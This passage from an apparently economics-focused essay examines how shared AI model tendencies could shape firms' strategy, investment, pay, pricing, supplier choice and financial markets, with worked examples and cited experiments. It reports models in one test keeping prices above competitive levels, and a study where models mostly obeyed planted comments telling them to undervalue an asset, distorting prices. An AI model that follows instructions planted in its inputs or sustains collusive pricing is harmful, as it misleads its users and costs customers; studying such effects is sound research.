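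This comparison overstates the similarity. Spiro calculates the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters answering the same question share its outcome, so their errors move together even when their forecasts are unrelated. If half of all events happen, two people who pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1 will have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The figure for people would be comparable only if it came from the same questions.

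*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ross and colleagues cite its result as roughly 60% agreement across more than 350 models. Two models that chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

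Spiro's data are a reason for caution about replacing people with models. The human community's combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, while the three models' errors ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. So far there is no sign that the models have affected this community. Its forecasts on 179 questions moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, but this movement disappeared once the analysis controlled for both sets of forecasts moving towards the truth. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and expert forecasters are probably the people least likely to copy a model.

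### When a popular strategy pays less

Advice that is good for one firm can stop being good when many firms follow it. Suppose 100 firms serve a market where premium products earn a total profit of 60 and low-cost products earn 40, and firms with the same strategy share its profit equally. With 60 premium firms and 40 low-cost firms, every firm earns 1.0. If a tilt toward premium raises the number of premium firms to 80, each of them earns 60/80 = 0.75, while the 20 low-cost firms earn 40/20 = 2.0 each.

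If 40% of firms ask a model that recommends the premium strategy 95% of the time, and the pass-through is 30%, the number of premium firms rises from 60 to about 64. Premium firms then earn 0.93 each and low-cost firms earn 1.12. Reaching 80 premium firms would take an extreme level of influence, with nearly all firms asking the model and moving almost 60% of the way to its recommendation. Firms would also notice that low-cost rivals were earning more, and some would switch back, though slowly in industries where changing strategy means building a new factory.

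A model could avoid the crowding by recommending the premium strategy to 60% of the firms that ask and the low-cost strategy to the rest. At that split both strategies earn the same, so a client would lose nothing by getting its recommendation at random. But models have trouble varying their answers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models and 301 people twelve open requests, such as naming any city in the world. Participants in one group only had to give a valid answer, while those in another were rewarded only if their answer differed from a partner's. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

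| Pair | No reason to differ | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 4% |

The models often wrote, correctly, that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93% of the time when it should have differed, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched theirs only 11% and 12% of the time. Asking a model to write a long list and pick from it at random also reduced matches. Naming a city is much simpler than choosing a strategy, but if a hundred firms ask the same model how to stand out, many of them may get the same idea and end up selling similar products.

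### What each tilt would do

Risk-averse models would reduce or increase investment depending on whether they are more or less cautious than the managers they advise. Suppose firms consider projects with a standard deviation of 30% and expected returns spread evenly from 5% to 15%, and managers without AI advice approve those above 10%. By the earlier estimates, GPT-4o would set the cutoff at about 11.3% and GPT-4o mini at about 8.4%. If 40% of firms consult the model and the pass-through is 30%, the share of projects approved falls from 50% to 48.4% with GPT-4o and rises to 51.9% with GPT-4o mini.

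The same comparison works for share prices. In a standard model where investors hold all their wealth in shares, the extra return they require over a safe asset is their relative risk aversion multiplied by the variance of returns. The index fund in the survey of fifty models had returns with a standard deviation of about 18%, so investors as risk-averse as GPT-4o would require about 4.5 extra percentage points a year, and investors as risk-averse as GPT-4o mini about 2.6. The fund returned 4.8 points more than the bond, so GPT-4o is about as cautious as the investors behind those returns.

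If models became more cautious than people, lenders would gain from safer borrowers and established companies from fewer new rivals, while workers and shareholders with diversified savings would lose. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that firms could fully correct for this caution. Shared caution could restrain reckless borrowing during a boom, but in a recession it would lead many firms to cut spending at the same time.

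A model that applies a low discount rate favours projects that pay off late. If managers who use a discount rate of 12% move towards a model's 5%, they will spend more on research, training and long-lived equipment, which will benefit future workers and customers. The extra borrowing would push up interest rates and cancel part of the effect, unless savers also followed advice to be patient and lent more. This tilt is the most likely to help, because managers under pressure to show quarterly results may neglect the long term. But if models also recommend long-term plans to firms short of cash, a credit crunch would bankrupt more of them at once.

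The models' tilt toward sharing would affect wages. In the task-assignment test, GPT-5 gave up about 23% of the possible revenue to keep pay more equal. If 40% of firms consulted a model and moved 30% of the way toward its choice, revenue would fall by about 2.8% on average. That estimate is probably too high, because the test named equal pay as a goal. Lower-paid workers would gain, and a narrower pay range might reduce resentment and staff turnover, which the test didn't measure. A company that kept paying for productivity could hire away the best workers, so the narrower range would last only if competitors adopted it too. In bargaining, the models' willingness to accept low offers would favour whoever negotiates without a model. For example, if job applicants delegated their salary talks to models and employers didn't, wages could fall.

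The effect on prices depends less on how many sellers use a model than on whether those sellers compete with each other. Prices stay high only when most sellers in a market avoid undercutting. If each seller independently has a 40% chance of letting a model set its prices, every seller does so in 16% of two-firm markets but only 2.6% of four-firm markets. The risk is much greater when one pricing service sells to a whole industry. In the two-firm game described earlier, a price of $1.69 instead of $1.47 costs customers about $20 a round and earns the two firms about $16 more in total. Customers would get almost nothing in return, though high prices might attract new sellers. GPT-5 priced close to the competitive level, so switching models could remove the effect or bring it back.

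A tilt towards differentiation mostly affects who serves customers on tight budgets. As more firms sell premium products, competition among them improves quality and lowers prices, but shoppers who want the cheapest option have fewer sellers to choose from. The remaining low-cost firms earn more, which should attract new ones. The tilt could help in industries where companies compete too much on price and too little on quality. But firms won't become distinctive if a model gives them all the same way of doing it.

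The preference for famous suppliers is the most likely to reinforce itself. Suppose a well-known supplier has 30% of the market, 40% of buyers ask a model that always recommends it, and the pass-through is 30%. Its share rises to 38.4%. If the new customers add reviews and the next group of buyers starts from that larger share, it rises to 45.8%, and then to 52.3% with the group after that. Buyers do avoid some bad unknown suppliers this way, but a new supplier has to offer something extra to be considered, such as the 7.3% discount that brought Chu and Hou's invented brands level on average. A company with a profit margin of 5% can't afford that. Zhi and colleagues worry about a similar effect in finance, where recommendations that always favour the same companies could inflate their share prices.

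Whether this growth continues depends on how the market responds. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which models choose the carriers. On the first day their choices agreed to an extreme degree, as theory predicts. How long this lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded to those choices, not on which models took part. A full carrier can raise its prices or turn customers away, which sends some of them to its rivals. A software company can serve a million more customers without running out of capacity, so capacity limits its growth much less.

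### Why firms might share a model that makes them worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms may keep using a shared model even when it does harm. In their setup, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a shared program. The program is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

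In an invented example of how this can go wrong, one of three candidates is a star and the other two are ordinary. A firm's own recruiters rank the star first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The shared program ranks the star first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the star, averaged over which firm hires first.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the program |
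|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 44% | 42.25% |
| Firm uses the program | 47.5% | 42.5% |

A firm has a better chance of hiring the star if it uses the program, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. But each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, less than the 44% it had with its own recruiters. When both use the program, neither hires the star if the program ranks her last. With separate recruiters, the second firm judges the candidates independently and may notice someone the first one missed.

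Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate program that produces this trap, under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. The trap disappears if the program is accurate enough. In the example, a program that ranked the star first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time would leave both firms better off.

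Critics argue that the damage is small when firms have a choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the option of sharing a technology can reduce total welfare only modestly, because firms that benefit from independent information will look for it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market with advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In the example, the chance that one of the firms hires the star falls from 88% to 85%, but it couldn't fall below 84.5%, because a firm would then do better by going back to its own recruiters.

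This seems right for firms that know how accurate the program is and how many rivals use it. A manager who asks a chatbot for a strategy usually knows neither. She receives an answer that looks tailored to her company and can't easily tell that her competitors received the same one, so the incentive to leave is weaker in practice than in theory. The critics also show that firms can share a program without losing information if it averages many independent estimates. By that standard, the models' shared training data is a bigger problem than firms' use of the same tool.

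### Markets full of model-driven traders

In product markets, a premium firm loses when others copy it, but in financial markets, an investor who buys early gains when others buy too. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment originally designed for people. Six traders forecast next period's price of an asset that pays a dividend of 3, and the current price is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the dividends are worth. If everyone forecasts 80, the price is about 79, so the mistaken forecast nearly comes true.

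One study tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Mini, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash, as traders in markets that ran for 50 periods each. When all six traders used the same model, some models settled at the correct price and others produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. When the traders used different models, the same set-up could produce a stable market in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. Advanced models that stayed close to the correct price among themselves began to follow trends when the other traders did, which raised their profits but could also make prices more volatile. Mixing models therefore doesn't guarantee stability, since a few trend-followers can lead the others to follow trends too.

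Other experiments disagree about how model traders behave. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices usually stayed near the correct value, whether the traders all used one model or a mixture, and that the traders' results were more alike than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found human-like habits, such as expecting recent price rises to continue, but a much closer link between expectations and trades than people have. A change in the models' shared beliefs would therefore reach prices quickly.

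Ross and colleagues tested what happens when models share good or bad information. In their market, an asset's true value rises from 100 to 120 and later falls to 90. As Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 model replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. Then they gave every model the same eight comments in each round, claiming that the published value was 25% to 30% too high and instructing traders to use a lower one. With only models trading, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Sonnet traded in the right direction 42% of the time, less often than chance.

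This shows that shared information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but it isn't evidence about tilts, because the mistake came from the comments and the models mostly followed the instructions in them. Human traders didn't see the same comments, so it's unclear whether they would have resisted.

Federal Reserve research is more reassuring. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to repeat classic experiments on herding, in which traders copy others and ignore their own information. The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people, which could mean fewer bubbles. But when the prompt told them to maximise profit, as a firm would normally instruct its trading agent, they herded where copying others was the best choice.

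In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu objects that almost all the information available to a model is public. The paper's experiment gives each trader a private signal, and trusting those signals leads traders to make different trades. In a real market, two funds may ignore each other and still buy the same shares because both use the same model to analyze the same news. Experiments on copying can't detect this, since neither fund copies anyone.

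### How far do differences between models dilute the effect?

The effect of a tilt across many firms depends on the average lean of the models they use. In the choice between returns of 5% and 10% described earlier, GPT-4o would take the riskier portfolio 39% of the time and GPT-4o mini 68%. If half the users asked each model, the average would be about 54%, so the overall split among firms that began evenly divided would hardly change. Differences between models can therefore cancel most of the effect of caution. They would not cancel the lean towards differentiation, because almost all the models in the strategy experiment shared it. Tilts in the choice between exploring new markets and exploiting existing ones would partly cancel, because the models disagreed about it.

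Using several models instead of one reduces the average error less when the models share mistakes. Ross and colleagues had seven models respond to 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and value. What remained had a correlation of about 0.48 between models, judging by the reported variances. If 40% of firms give a model's forecast a 30% weight and all use the same model, the average error has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Dividing those firms among three models with a correlation of 0.48 reduces it to 0.10, while three models with independent errors would reduce it to 0.07. The real correlation of mistakes may be lower, because the scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' opinions, and two good models may sensibly respond to these in the same way.

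The evidence conflicts on whether buying models from different companies reduces correlation. Ross and colleagues found that correlation rose with models' general ability and that sharing a provider made no significant difference, but they had only 21 pairs of models, few of which came from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, with far more models, found that a shared developer does increase correlation. Both found that better models are more alike. In theoretical work, *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) finds that competing companies may end up with the same predictor simply because their data improve. Models may therefore become less varied as they improve, and each firm has a reason to choose the best one even if everyone would benefit from more variety.

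Model updates can also shift many firms' decisions at once. Suppose half the users rely on one provider, which replaces a model as cautious as GPT-4o with one as bold as GPT-4o mini. If 40% of firms ask a model and the pass-through is 30%, about 170 firms in 10,000 would switch to the riskier choice at the same time, without any change in their circumstances. Firms could reduce this risk by updating at different times.

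Firms can also make their prompts differ more from one another. Ballestero and colleagues found that models agreed less often when each received a different persona. Adding private sales and cost figures should reduce agreement further, because those figures differ from firm to firm.
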